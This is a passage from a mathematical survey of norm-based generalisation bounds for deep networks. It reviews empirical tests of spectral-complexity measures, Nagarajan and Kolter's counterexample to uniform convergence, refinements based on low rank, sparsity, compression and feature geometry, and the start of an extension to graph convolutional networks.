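|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | −0.56 | −0.48 | −0.56 | −0.40 |
| Spectral bound, starting weights as reference | −0.58 | −0.51 | −0.63 | −0.46 |
| Spectral bound, zero reference | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.62 | −0.33 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

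The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path from an input to an output, adds up these products and takes the square root. The sharpness measure is larger when a smaller worst-case change to the weights, relative to each weight's size, raises the training error to 10%. For comparison, the true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 would score τ = 0.71 and Ψ = 0.49 on CIFAR-10.

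The spectral measures do worse than guessing. A τ of −0.54 means the measure orders only about 23% of the pairs correctly, compared with an expected 50% for guessing. On CIFAR-10, the spectral bound with zero reference matrices is negatively correlated with the generalisation gap for all seven settings.

The largest negative score, −0.91, is for depth, but it is little evidence about the trained weights. Deeper networks in this collection had smaller gaps, so any measure that always grows with depth gets this score, including the number of parameters. Jiang and colleagues also tried taking the L-th root of the spectral product and multiplying by the depth L, which gives a depth score of +0.91. This does not change the ranking of networks of equal depth, so Ψ only rises from −0.48 to −0.22.

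The failures for dropout (−0.76) and learning rate (−0.67) are therefore more informative. More dropout and higher learning rates usually reduced the generalisation gap but increased the spectral measures. Using the starting weights as reference matrices gave slightly worse scores than using zero.

These results are compatible with the AlexNet experiments. Spectral complexity tracked the difficulty of the data when the training method was fixed, but it moved in the wrong direction when the training method changed and the data were fixed. The second result matters more to most people who want to compare networks, because they have one dataset and several training methods.

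### Worst cases instead of averages

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that we should judge a theory by its worst predictions, because an average can hide complete failures. Dziugaite and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, training set size and dataset, using ten random seeds for each. They compared pairs of combinations that differ in one setting, and discarded differences in the generalisation gap that could be sampling noise in the test set. The sign-error of a measure is the share of comparisons in which it predicts the wrong direction of change in the gap, so tossing a coin would give 0.5.

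Each of the 24 measures had a sign-error of 1 for at least one pair of combinations, meaning it was wrong on that pair for every seed. The spectral measures also did poorly on average, as in the study by Jiang and colleagues, while the path norm and some PAC-Bayes measures did better. Width was hard to test because it hardly affected the error of these heavily overparameterised networks, so only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained after the noise filter.

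Neither study tested exactly the quantity R in Theorem 1.1. Dziugaite and colleagues adapted their formula for the spectral bound from the earlier study. Its correction factor uses Frobenius norms, like the PAC-Bayes bound, and these are calculated from the convolution kernels instead of the full matrices. However, the product of the spectral norms scores similarly poorly on its own, so a different correction factor could correct the ranking only by reversing the order that the product gives.

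The studies by Jiang and colleagues and by Dziugaite and colleagues both used small convolutional networks without skip connections. Their results differ on some details, partly because most of the networks in Jiang's study used dropout and none in Dziugaite's did. For example, Jiang and colleagues found measures that predict the effect of depth well on CIFAR-10, whereas Dziugaite and colleagues found none that did much better than chance on average.

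### Why a correct ranking would not be an explanation

Jiang and colleagues distinguish two ways a measure could rank networks correctly. A training setting might lower the measure, which might in turn reduce the generalisation gap. Or the setting might lower the measure and the gap separately, in which case lowering the measure by some other means would not reduce the gap.

To look for the first kind of relation, they tested how much knowing which of two networks scores higher on a measure helps predict which has the larger generalisation gap, when up to two settings are known. The resulting score ignores whether the relation is positive or negative. On a scale from 0 to 1, the spectral bound scored 0.036, better than the path norm's 0.024. Spectral complexity therefore carries some information about generalisation, but the relation has the opposite sign to the one the theorem suggests.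 Dziugaite and colleagues object that this test cannot establish a cause, since settings outside the chosen two may still affect both the measure and the gap.

We can also raise the spectral complexity R of a ReLU network without changing its predictions, so a high R is not enough to cause a high error. Take two layers whose weight matrices are both the 2 × 2 identity. Multiply the weights entering the first hidden unit by 10 and divide the weights leaving it by 10. The network still computes the same function, so its error stays the same, but the product of the spectral norms rises from 1 to 10 and R rises from 5.7 to 31.

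Dziugaite and colleagues make a similar point about support vector machines, which are linear classifiers chosen to have large margins. One can bound their error using the length of the learned weight vector, even though multiplying that vector by a positive constant changes no prediction. The length is informative only because the training method and the data together determine it. Such bounds can still be useful, but we should expect them to predict well only for networks trained in similar ways. For the ReLU network, one can also compute R for many rescaled versions and keep the smallest value, since Theorem 1.1 holds for all of them at once.

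### Adding training data

A bound should shrink as the training set grows, because the generalisation gap usually does. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested this on MNIST with fully connected networks of five layers and width 1,024. They trained with SGD on one example at a time until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, which let them use γ = 10 for every training set size m.

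The test error fell roughly like m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training examples, but the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least like m^0.68. With ten times as many examples, the test error would fall to 37% of its earlier value, while the bounds would become at least about 4.8 times as large. The bounds grew mainly because the product of the spectral norms grew about in proportion to m. Dividing by √m does not offset this growth, and neither do the margins, because training stopped at the same margin each time.

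Better reference matrices would probably not solve the problem. The distance of the trained weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as m^0.4. The distance between two networks trained from the same start on different samples grew similarly, so distances would still grow even if the reference point were at the centre of all the trained networks. By this criterion the older parameter-counting bounds are better, because they always fall as 1/√m for a fixed network.

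However, the growth depends on how the networks are trained. Nagarajan and Kolter report that the bounds behaved better with larger batches. In the experiments of Dziugaite and colleagues, most measures correctly predicted the effect of more data. This is partly because all their measures include a division by √m, so a measure would shrink with more data even if its other terms stayed constant. Some still failed, notably the product of the Frobenius norms in shallow, narrow networks. Anyone who reports a bound as an explanation of generalisation should therefore compute it for several training set sizes.

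### An example in which uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the fault lay in uniform convergence itself, and constructed a classification problem to prove that it can fail. Each input has two parts. The first part lies in a few dimensions and equals 2yu, where y = ±1 is the class and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The second part is Gaussian noise in D dimensions, with variance 32/D in each, so its squared length is about 32. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 for each example. This gives the weights

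w_1 = 2mu for the first part, and w_2 = Σ_i y_i · (noise of example i) for the second.

The classifier is right when its output times y is positive. If D = 1,000m, this product takes the following values:

- On a new input, the first part contributes 4. The noise contributes a random number with standard deviation of about 1, so the classifier is almost always right.
- On a training input, the noise also meets its own copy inside w_2, which adds about 32. The total is about 36.
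- On a training input with the sign of its noise reversed, the total is about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier is wrong.

Let S be the training set and S′ the same set with the noise in each example negated. The classifier trained on S has almost no error on new data but misclassifies every example in S′. Yet S′ is as likely as S to be drawn as the training set, because Gaussian noise is symmetric.

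A two-sided uniform convergence bound limits the absolute gap between training and test error for every classifier in a class, on all training sets except a small fraction δ. Nagarajan and Kolter take the smallest possible class, which contains only the classifiers that the algorithm learns from the remaining training sets. If δ is at most 1/4, both S and S′ are among these sets for at least half of all draws of S. The class then contains the classifier trained on S, which has almost no error on new data but an error of 1 on S′. The bound must therefore be close to 1, even though the gap between this classifier's error on S and on new data is close to 0.

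For this classifier, the spectrally normalised bound has a simple form. A linear classifier has one layer, whose spectral norm is the length of the weight vector, about 6√m. The inputs have length of about 5.7 and the training margins are about 36. The general form of the bound gives

5.7 × 6√m / (36 × √m) ≈ 0.94

before constants, however large m is. The theorem shows that no cleverer choice of norm could help here, as long as the resulting bound is two-sided. Nagarajan and Kolter also show that PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous in this example, although researchers usually state them in one direction only.

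A trained ReLU network can behave in the same way. In a second experiment, Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units to classify points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified every point in this new set, although the set again had the same distribution as the training data. They conjecture that SGD generally finds decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny irregularities near the training points.

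### Replies to the example

The example is consistent with the classical theorem that a class of classifiers is learnable only if uniform convergence holds for it. Learnability requires success on every distribution. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability and still fail to explain why one algorithm does well on one distribution.

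A more important limit is that the argument covers only two-sided bounds. The classifier does much worse on S′ than on new data, which is harmless in practice because a guarantee only has to rule out error on new data that is much higher than the training error. The argument would not apply to a bound that ruled out only this case. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this, but note that existing techniques control both directions and are not easy to make one-sided. Their result also leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

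*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) shows how to still use uniform convergence by applying it to a surrogate instead of the trained classifier. The surrogate may fit the training data less well, but it belongs to a class where uniform convergence holds. The trained classifier's error is at most the surrogate's error plus the probability that the two disagree on a new input.

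In the linear example, the surrogate could be the classifier with w_2 = 0. It has only a few weights, so even parameter counting gives a good bound, and it rarely disagrees with the trained classifier on new inputs. Nagarajan and Kolter had also considered this classifier, but argued that a bound on it would not fully explain why the original generalises. Showing that the two rarely disagree does need a separate argument, which here relies on knowing how the noise is distributed. So uniform convergence can provide part of an explanation even where it cannot provide all of it.

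The example is weaker evidence about Theorem 1.1 than the experiment on training set size. It shows that a bound of this type can be vacuous for reasons that a better norm would not fix. For an ordinary image classifier, however, the bound may instead be vacuous because the product of the spectral norms overestimates the Lipschitz constant by a large factor.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have used stricter tests, but the results have not restored confidence in norm-based measures. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, ask whether a measure stays stable under changes to training that barely affect test error. They trained ResNet-50 on up to 50,000 FashionMNIST images and computed the path norm, which had done well in the earlier rankings. With SGD, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near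 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. Reducing Adam's learning rate tenfold brought it back above 100,000. Test error changed little in comparison across these optimiser and learning-rate settings.

Zhang and Louis also prove that, for networks whose output does not depend on the scale of their weights, two training schedules can produce the same classifier at every step even though the weights grow much larger under one of them. Measures that use the raw weights can therefore differ between identical classifiers. When batch normalisation causes the scale invariance, merging it with the adjacent layer before computing the norms, as described earlier, removes the difference.

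A PAC-Bayes measure they tested was more stable, but it gave nearly identical values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the networks' errors on these datasets differ clearly. The normalised margins of Bartlett and colleagues did separate MNIST from CIFAR-10, so a measure can pass one of these tests and fail another.

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, repeated the ranking tests on CIFAR-10 with three architectures, using both the ordinary test images and corrupted or perturbed versions. The useful measures varied with the type of test image, and no family of measures was reliable throughout. Measures based on sharpness, or on how strongly the loss reacts to changes in the input, were among the best individual predictors on the altered images. Theorem 1.1 does not apply to these images because it assumes that new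 examples come from the same distribution as the training data. Nakai and colleagues also warn that choosing the network with the smallest gap can favour a less accurate one. For example, a network with 70% accuracy in training and 69% on new data has a smaller gap than one with 100% and 90%.

*Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) uses spectral complexity to measure training progress, plotting test error against R as R grows during training. For large training sets, the curves for different numbers of examples nearly coincide after each is rescaled by the point where its test error is lowest. This shows a regular relation between R and generalisation, but finding that point requires measuring test error, so the rescaled curves cannot be used to predict test error.

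Researchers have also looked for measures that change in the right direction as networks grow. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Li and Xu, 2026) replaces products of norms with a measure of how many directions the features in each layer use. In the paper's experiments, this measure fell as the networks became larger, whereas the spectral measures rise with depth. The paper's unconditional bound depends on the unknown data distribution. Computing it from the training sample alone requires a further condition, which Li and Xu have not yet derived from simpler properties of the features.

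## Tightening the bound for ordinary networks

The product of the spectral norms, the (2,1) ratios or the power of the depth can make the covering bound too large. Researchers have reduced each of these, but always with a drawback, such as a larger norm, an extra assumption or a partial return to counting parameters. For the product of the spectral norms, a lower bound shows that some drawback is unavoidable.

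### A lower bound for the spectral norm product

The lower bound is Theorem 3.4 of Bartlett and colleagues. It concerns all ReLU networks with one output, at least two inputs, at least two units in every hidden layer, and a product of spectral norms of at most r. The Rademacher complexity of this class on the training inputs is at least

c · ‖X‖_F · r / m

for some constant c. (The printed theorem leaves out the division by m, although the paper's definition of Rademacher complexity includes it.)

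The proof shows that the class contains every linear function a·x with ‖a‖ ≤ r/2. A ReLU network can compute such a function as follows:

- The first matrix has the rows a and −a, so after the ReLU one unit holds the positive part of a·x and another holds the negative part. Its spectral norm is √2 · ‖a‖.
- The middle matrices copy these two values and have norm 1. The ReLUs leave the values unchanged because neither is negative.
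- The last matrix subtracts the second value from the first and has norm √2.

The product of the norms is 2‖a‖, which is at most r. The linear function that best matches random signs ε_i is the one whose vector a points in the direction of Σ ε_i x_i. The complexity is therefore at least r/(2m) times the average length of that sum. By the Khintchine–Kahane inequality, this average is at least ‖X‖_F/√2, so we can take c = 1/(2√2) ≈ 0.35.

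The lower bound contains neither the depth nor the correction factor. With the spectral norms and inputs of the earlier three-layer example, it is about 0.013, while the covering bound is 3.7 even before constants and logarithms.

With many classes, however, some correction factor is necessary. One-layer networks with h inputs, h classes and spectral norm at most 1 show this when every training input is one of the h standard unit vectors, labelled by its position, with equally many examples of each. A diagonal matrix with entries ±1 gives every example of class j a margin equal to the jth diagonal entry. We can choose these h signs freely, so the margins can reach an average correlation of about √(2h/(πm)) with random signs. The product of the spectral norms is 1, so it cannot account for the factor √h. For these matrices the ratio ‖W‖_F/‖W‖ is √h, whereas the (2,1) ratio is h, so a smaller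 correction factor than the published one may still be possible.

*Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* argues that lower bounds like Theorem 3.4 reflect the scale of the outputs more than the complexity of the class. Doubling r doubles the largest possible output, but the ramp loss never exceeds 1, and the theorem does not apply to bounded losses. It therefore does not rule out ramp-loss bounds in which the product has a smaller exponent or appears only inside a logarithm.

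### Depth and the Frobenius norm

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir avoid the factor L^(3/2) and any explicit dependence on width. For ReLU networks with one output and inputs of norm at most B, they bound the Rademacher complexity by

(√(2 ln 2 · L) + 1) · B · ‖W_1‖_F · … · ‖W_L‖_F / √m.

Their proof removes one layer at a time, starting from the output. Let a hidden layer have the matrix W with rows w_k, and let g_i be its input on example i. Scaling a row by a positive number scales its ReLU output by the same number, so the squared length of Σ_i ε_i φ(W g_i), where φ is the ReLU, is a sum over the rows of ‖w_k‖² times a quantity that depends only on the direction of w_k. For a fixed Frobenius norm, this sum is largest when all rows but one are zero, which makes the layer act like a single unit. This step needs the Frobenius norm because a limit on the spectral norm would still allow h perpendicular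 rows, each with length equal to the limit.

Removing a layer introduces a factor of 2, and in older proofs of this kind these factors multiplied to 2^L. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir apply the argument to an exponential of the sum and take the logarithm at the end. This turns 2^L into L ln 2, and optimising the scale of the exponential reduces the dependence on depth to √L.

The Frobenius norms can increase the bound by much more than this reduces it. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) considers matrices with spectral norm 1 and r equal non-zero singular values. The product of their Frobenius norms is r^(L/2), so the number of examples must grow like r^L. For rank 4 and ten layers, r^L is about a million.

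For shallow networks, the small constant matters more. Suppose the three-layer example has a single output, whose weight row has length 2. The product of the Frobenius norms is then 4 · 4 · 2 = 32, and at γ = 1 the complexity term is 0.87 with all constants included, compared with several thousand from Lemma A.8. A norm-based bound can therefore be informative for a small network with two classes, at least if we fix the norms in advance. But adding a fourth layer of the same kind raises the term to 3.8.

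Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir also remove the bound's dependence on depth entirely, under a further assumption. If the product of the Frobenius norms is not much larger than the product of the spectral norms, some layer of a deep network has a ratio ‖W_i‖_F/‖W_i‖ close to 1, so its matrix is nearly rank one. Replacing that matrix with a rank-one matrix lets only a single number through the layer. The layers after it compute a function of that number, and such functions are easy to cover whatever the depth. The replacement introduces an error, so the bound falls only like m^(−1/4).

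The same idea works with spectral norms. Ledent and colleagues calculate one case where it gives a bound of order B · h · L · Π_i ‖W_i‖ / (γ · m^(1/3)), up to logarithms. The covering bound with its largest possible correction factor has L^(3/2)/√m in place of L/m^(1/3). The newer bound is therefore smaller only when L exceeds m^(1/3), which is about 37 layers for 50,000 examples.

### Replacing worst-case factors with measurements

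The covering proof uses worst-case limits on the size of each layer's input and on the growth of errors in later layers. *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation* (Wei and Ma, 2019) replaces these limits with the norms of the hidden layers' outputs and of the Jacobians (the matrices of derivatives of later layers with respect to earlier ones), both measured on the training data.

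The difference can be large. Suppose a network has ten layers that alternate between the two matrices of norm 2 from the first section, which undo each other. For each layer, the product of the other nine spectral norms is 512. But the input to any layer is at most twice as long as the network's input, and the later layers magnify an error at most twofold. These two factors of 2 never occur at the same layer, so the measured version replaces 512 with at most 2.

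Measurements on the training inputs do not directly bound the size of a hidden layer on new inputs, where it might be much larger. Wei and Ma solve this with an augmented loss, which rises to 1 when a hidden layer or a Jacobian exceeds a preset threshold and otherwise equals the original loss. It is never smaller than the original loss, so a bound on its average for new data also bounds the error. The cover can then use the thresholds in place of the products of norms. The method needs smooth nonlinearities, because the Jacobian of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off.

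Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) reach a similar goal with PAC-Bayes in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience*. They show that if a network's layers resist noise on the training data, they also do so on most new inputs. This avoids the worst-case condition over all inputs in the proof by Neyshabur and colleagues, and removes the product of the spectral norms from the bound. However, they assume that no ReLU receives an input too close to zero on the training data, because noise could switch such a unit on or off.

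This assumption is hard to meet. A network with ten layers of 1,000 units has 500 million such values on 50,000 examples. If the values were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the smallest absolute value would be about 2 × 10^(−9), and a bound that grows with its inverse would be very large.

### Bounding a compressed copy

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, bound the error of a smaller network g that imitates the trained network f. Suppose that g comes from a list of K networks fixed in advance, and that its scores differ from those of f by at most γ/2 on every training example. Then g can misclassify a training example only if f gives it a margin of at most γ. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all K networks at once gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

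error of g on new data ≤ training margin error of f at γ + √(ln(K/δ)/(2m)).

If g has q weights, each with 16 possible values, ln K is about 2.8q. With 50,000 examples, the last term is below 1 if q is less than about 36,000, but below 0.1 only if q is less than about 360.

How far a network can shrink depends on how well it suppresses random errors. Arora and colleagues compress each matrix by random projection and measure this resistance by the layer cushion μ_i. It is the largest number for which

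‖W_i x‖ ≥ μ_i · ‖W_i‖_F · ‖x‖

holds for every vector x that reaches layer i from a training example. For a random vector the corresponding ratio is about 1/√h, and for one in the direction that W_i stretches most it is ‖W_i‖/‖W_i‖_F. A second cushion, μ_(i→), makes the same comparison for the Jacobians from layer i to the layers after it. Up to logarithms and a constant for the nonlinearities, the compressed network needs

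q ≈ (L² · max ‖f(x)‖² / γ²) · Σ_i 1/(μ_i² · μ_(i→)²)

weights, where the maximum is over the training inputs. The cushions describe how the layers act on real inputs, so there is no product of spectral norms.

However, the guarantee applies to g, and extending it to f also requires a bound on how often the two networks disagree on new inputs, as with the surrogates in the previous section. Later researchers have made compression much more effective, and Ledent and colleagues list it among the methods that give non-vacuous bounds for practical architectures.

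### Counting shared weights once

As noted earlier, the covering bound ignores that the rows of a convolution's large matrix share weights. Long and Sedghi (2020), in *Size-free generalization bounds for convolutional neural networks*, avoid this by covering the filter weights themselves. A cover for p weights has a logarithm of about p · ln(Π_i ‖W_i‖/ε), so the product of the spectral norms appears only inside a logarithm. If every layer has a spectral norm of at most 1 + ν, that product is at most e^(νL). In the summary by Ledent and colleagues, the resulting bound is of order

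√(p · ν · L / m).

The size of the image does not appear. But for a layer of 3 × 3 filters with 64 channels in and out, p is 36,864, so with 50,000 examples √(p/m) is already 0.86 for this layer alone. *On measuring excess capacity in neural networks* (Graf, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound of order √(pL/m) that also covers residual networks and has much smaller constants.

*Norm-based generalisation bounds for deep multi-class convolutional neural networks* (2021) keeps the norms and still counts each filter once. Before the last layer, the contribution of layer i to its correction factor is

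(largest patch entering layer i) · ‖(W_i − M_i)ᵀ‖_(2,1) · √(number of output positions) · (amplification by later layers).

Here W_i is the small matrix with one row per filter, and a patch is the part of the input that a filter is applied to at one position. The square root appears because errors of size ε at w positions combine to a Euclidean norm of ε√w. In the earlier example of 64 filters of length 0.5 and a 32 × 32 output, the large matrix has a (2,1) norm of 32,768. The new bound uses 32 · √1,024 = 1,024 instead, and it uses the norm of a single patch rather than that of the whole input.

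### Low-rank weight matrices

Ledent and colleagues combine parameter counting with a norm-based bound for matrices of low or nearly low rank. Let σ_1, σ_2, … be the singular values of W_i, the largest of which is ‖W_i‖. For p between 0 and 2, define the soft rank

r_i(p) = Σ_k (σ_k/‖W_i‖)^p.

The numerator, Σ_k σ_k^p, is the pth power of the Schatten quasi-norm. At p = 0 the soft rank is the number of non-zero singular values, which is the ordinary rank, and at p = 2 it is ‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖².

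With zero reference matrices and h_i for the width of layer i, their Theorem 3.2 bounds the generalisation gap of the ramp loss by

Õ( √(L³/m) + (2L/γ)^(p/(p+2)) · √(L/m) · √(T_1 + … + T_L) ),

T_i = (B · Π_j ‖W_j‖)^(2p_i/(p_i+2)) · r_i(p_i)^(2/(p_i+2)) · (h_i + h_(i−1))^(1+p_i/(p_i+2)),

plus the usual allowance for the probability of failure. Here p is the largest of the p_i. The bound holds for all values of p_i at once, so we can choose the best ones after training.

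| p_i | Contribution T_i |
|---|---|
| 0 | rank(W_i) · (h_i + h_(i−1)) |
| 1 | (B · Π_j ‖W_j‖)^(2/3) · r_i(1)^(2/3) · (h_i + h_(i−1))^(4/3) |
| 2 | B · Π_j ‖W_j‖ · (‖W_i‖_F/‖W_i‖) · (h_i + h_(i−1))^(3/2) |

At p_i = 0, the norms disappear and the bound reduces to a parameter count for a low-rank matrix. Even at p_i = 2, the bound contains only the square root of the norm product, but it depends on a higher power of the width than the 2017 bounds do.

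The proof splits each matrix at a threshold τ. If Σ_k σ_k^p ≤ M^p, at most (M/τ)^p singular values exceed τ. These form a low-rank matrix, which the proof covers by counting its parameters. The remaining singular values form a matrix whose squared Frobenius norm is at most τ² times its smaller dimension, and a norm-based cover is enough for this part. Raising τ makes the first cover smaller and the second larger. For inputs of norm 1 and distance ε, the proof balances the two at τ = M^(p/(p+2)) · ε^(2/(p+2)), which produces the exponents in T_i.

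The matrices in the three-layer example can have rank exactly 4. With p_i = 0, the main term before constants and logarithms is then √(3 · 3 · 200 · 4/50,000) ≈ 0.38, compared with 1.34 for √(pL/m), where p is the number of weights, and 3.7 for the covering bound. But the theorem's explicit constants and logarithms raise 0.38 to about 12,000. Part of this increase is avoidable, because Dudley's integral doesn't require a factor of ln m when p_i = 0. Removing the avoidable part would still leave about 570.

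Approximate low rank helps less in this example. If the 96 zero singular values of each matrix are 0.01 instead, the rank rises from 4 to 100. At p_i = 0.5 the soft rank is about 11, but the larger powers of the norms and the width cancel most of the gain. The best common value, p_i ≈ 0.3, reduces the main term by only about 8% compared with p_i = 0.

Ledent and colleagues tested the bound on MNIST with networks designed to have low rank. They put four linear layers before each of the three nonlinear hidden layers and used the strongest weight decay that kept accuracy at or above 90%. Weight decay on a stack of linear layers favours a low-rank product, because the smallest total squared Frobenius norm of k factors with product A is k · Σ_j σ_j^(2/k), where the σ_j are the singular values of A. As the width rose from 300 to 700, their bound grew more slowly than the other bounds they compared,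 while the accuracy and the gap hardly changed.

The networks trained on CIFAR-10 had three convolutional and five fully connected layers, with all spectral norms limited to 1. The best p_i was often 0 for the convolutional layers and larger for the fully connected ones. Convolutional layers have less to gain from low rank. In the example with 64 channels, a filter matrix of rank r counts as (64 + 576) · r parameters, which is below the full 36,864 only if r is less than 58, and the maximum rank is 64.

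All these comparisons leave out constants and logarithms, and Ledent and colleagues describe their bounds as vacuous for large networks. A version with the augmented loss replaces the earlier layers' norms with measured activations but keeps the norms of the later layers. The theorem also needs low-rank weights, whereas most research on trained networks has found low-rank activations.

### Sparse connections

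A diagonal matrix has full rank but few non-zero entries. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (November 2026) applies the same splitting argument to individual weights, covering the few large ones by counting and the many small ones by their norm. With ‖W_i‖_p for the pth root of Σ |w|^p over the entries w of W_i, and 0 < p_i ≤ 1, its main term is

√(L/m) · γ^(−p/(p+2)) · ( Σ_i [B · h_i√h_(i−1) · ‖W_i‖_(p_i) · Π_(j≠i) ‖W_j‖]^(2p_i/(3p_i+2)) )^((3p+2)/(2p+4)),

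where p is again the largest p_i. For the last layer, √(h_L h_(L−1)) replaces h_L√h_(L−1). If every p_i is 1, the norms of the other layers enter only through a cube root, and so does the margin. As all p_i approach 0, the expression becomes

√( (L/m) · (number of non-zero weights) ).

The bound does not require knowing in advance which weights will be non-zero. If 10,000 of a million weights are non-zero, there are about e^56,000 ways to choose their positions, so covering every choice adds only about 5.6 per non-zero weight to the logarithm of the cover's size.

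Neither the sparse bound nor the low-rank bound is always tighter. For an h × h diagonal matrix with no zeros on the diagonal, the parameter count is h in the sparse bound and about h² in the low-rank bound. For a rank-one matrix without zeros, the counts are reversed. In the three-layer example, setting 90% of the weights to zero would reduce √(pL/m) from 1.34 to 0.42, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

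The paper's experiments used CIFAR-10 and networks with three convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers of width 400 to 1,000. A penalty on the square roots of the weights' magnitudes encouraged sparsity during training. Again leaving out logarithmic factors, the sparse and low-rank bounds were both much smaller than the parameter-counting bound of Graf and colleagues, but they were still vacuous at realistic sizes. Even ignoring constants, with eight layers and 50,000 examples the limiting expression falls below 1 only if at most 6,250 weights are non-zero.

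### The geometry of the learned features

Li and Xu start from the single trained network instead of from a class of networks with similar norms. As in PAC-Bayes, we fix a prior π over networks before seeing the data. The pointwise dimension of a network f at distance ε is

ln( 1 / π(networks within distance ε of f) ),

where the distance between two networks is the difference between their generalisation gaps. For a loss between 0 and 1, their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network satisfies

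generalisation gap ≤ C · ( min over ε of [ ε + √(pointwise dimension/m) ] + √(ln(2 ln(2m)/δ)/m) )

for a constant C.

In PAC-Bayes, we can take the posterior to be the prior restricted to the ball of networks around f. Its KL divergence from the prior is exactly the pointwise dimension. All networks in the ball have nearly the same gap as f, so the guarantee transfers to f without a margin. If the prior is uniform over a cube of k weights but the loss near f depends on only r of them, the other k − r weights add nothing to the pointwise dimension, which is about r · ln(1/ε).

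In a deep network, a change to W_i affects the training outputs only through the features that enter layer i. Let F_(i−1) be the matrix of these features, with one column per training example. If its columns occupy only r directions, changing W_i in any other direction has no effect on these outputs. About h_i · r numbers then describe the relevant part of W_i. The prior cannot know the r directions in advance, so the proof also covers the possible subspaces, which adds about h_(i−1) · r numbers. Li and Xu summarise the result as

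generalisation gap ≲ √( (1/m) · Σ_i (h_i + h_(i−1)) · d_eff(F_(i−1) F_(i−1)ᵀ) ),

where d_eff, the effective dimension, is a smoothed rank that gives little weight to small eigenvalues. This resembles the low-rank bound at p_i = 0, with the rank of the features in place of the rank of the weights. It therefore fits the evidence on trained networks better. In a ResNet that Li and Xu trained on CIFAR-10, most layers had an effective rank close to zero.

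Training cannot compress the raw inputs that the first layer receives. For CIFAR-10 and a first layer of width 1,000, this layer's contribution to the expression is below 1 only if the effective dimension of the images is below about 12.

The inequality also omits constants and some logarithms, so its right side is not yet a limit on an error rate. The unconditional theorem depends on the unknown distribution because new inputs may use directions that the training examples do not. Computing the bound from the training sample alone requires a further condition, that the sample reveals the relevant subspaces accurately enough. Li and Xu suggest that splitting the sample might avoid this condition. That would make the bound computable, but the held-out data could also estimate the error directly and much more tightly.

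## Extending the bound to graph convolutional networks

The bounds so far apply to networks whose input is a single vector, such as a picture. A molecule or a social network is better described by a graph, because the connections also carry information. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Networks* (Liao, Urtasun and Zemel, 2020) extends the proof by Neyshabur and colleagues to networks that take graphs as inputs. Most of the proof stays the same, but it needs a new perturbation lemma, which brings a measure of the graph into the bound.

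### Graphs and graph convolutions

A graph consists of N nodes and a set of edges, each joining two different nodes. Nodes joined by an edge are neighbours, and the degree of a node is its number of neighbours. The adjacency matrix A is the N × N matrix with A_ij = 1 if nodes i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Each node also has a vector of features, for example the properties of an atom. These vectors are the rows of the feature matrix X.

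A graph convolutional network (GCN), a design that Kipf and Welling introduced in 2016, repeatedly mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours. To include the node's own features in the mixture, we add a self-loop, an edge from the node to itself, which changes A to A + I. Let d_i be the degree of node i plus one, so that it counts the self-loop. The normalised diffusion matrix P has the entries

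P_ij = 1/√(d_i d_j) if i = j or if i and j are neighbours, and P_ij = 0 otherwise.

Starting from H_0 = X, the convolution layers k = 1, …, L − 1 compute

H_k = ReLU(P H_{k−1} W_k).

The last layer, the readout, averages the rows of H_{L−1} over all nodes and multiplies the average by W_L, which gives one score per class. The L layers include the readout, so L − 1 of them are convolutions. All nodes share weights, so one network can process graphs of any size. Because the features are rows here, each weight matrix is the transpose of its counterpart in earlier sections, which leaves its spectral and Frobenius norms unchanged.

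The spectral norm of P is 1. For any vector x, xᵀPx is a sum of terms x_i x_j/√(d_i d_j), each with absolute value at most ½(x_i²/d_i + x_j²/d_j). Each node i appears d_i times as the first index and d_i times as the second, so |xᵀPx| is at most Σ_i x_i². Since P is symmetric, its spectral norm is therefore at most 1, and the vector with entries √d_i attains this bound.

Even so, a convolution can enlarge the features of a single node. In a star graph with one central node joined to three outer nodes, d_i is 4 for the centre and 2 for the others. The centre's new features are 0.25 times its old features plus about 0.35 times those of each neighbour, and these coefficients add up to 1.31. For an outer node, the coefficients add up to 0.85.

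### Classifying whole graphs

The task is to classify whole graphs. Each training example consists of a graph, its node features and its label. For example, the PROTEINS dataset contains 1,113 graphs of protein structures in two classes, and the largest graph has 620 nodes. Liao and colleagues trained on 1,002 of these graphs.

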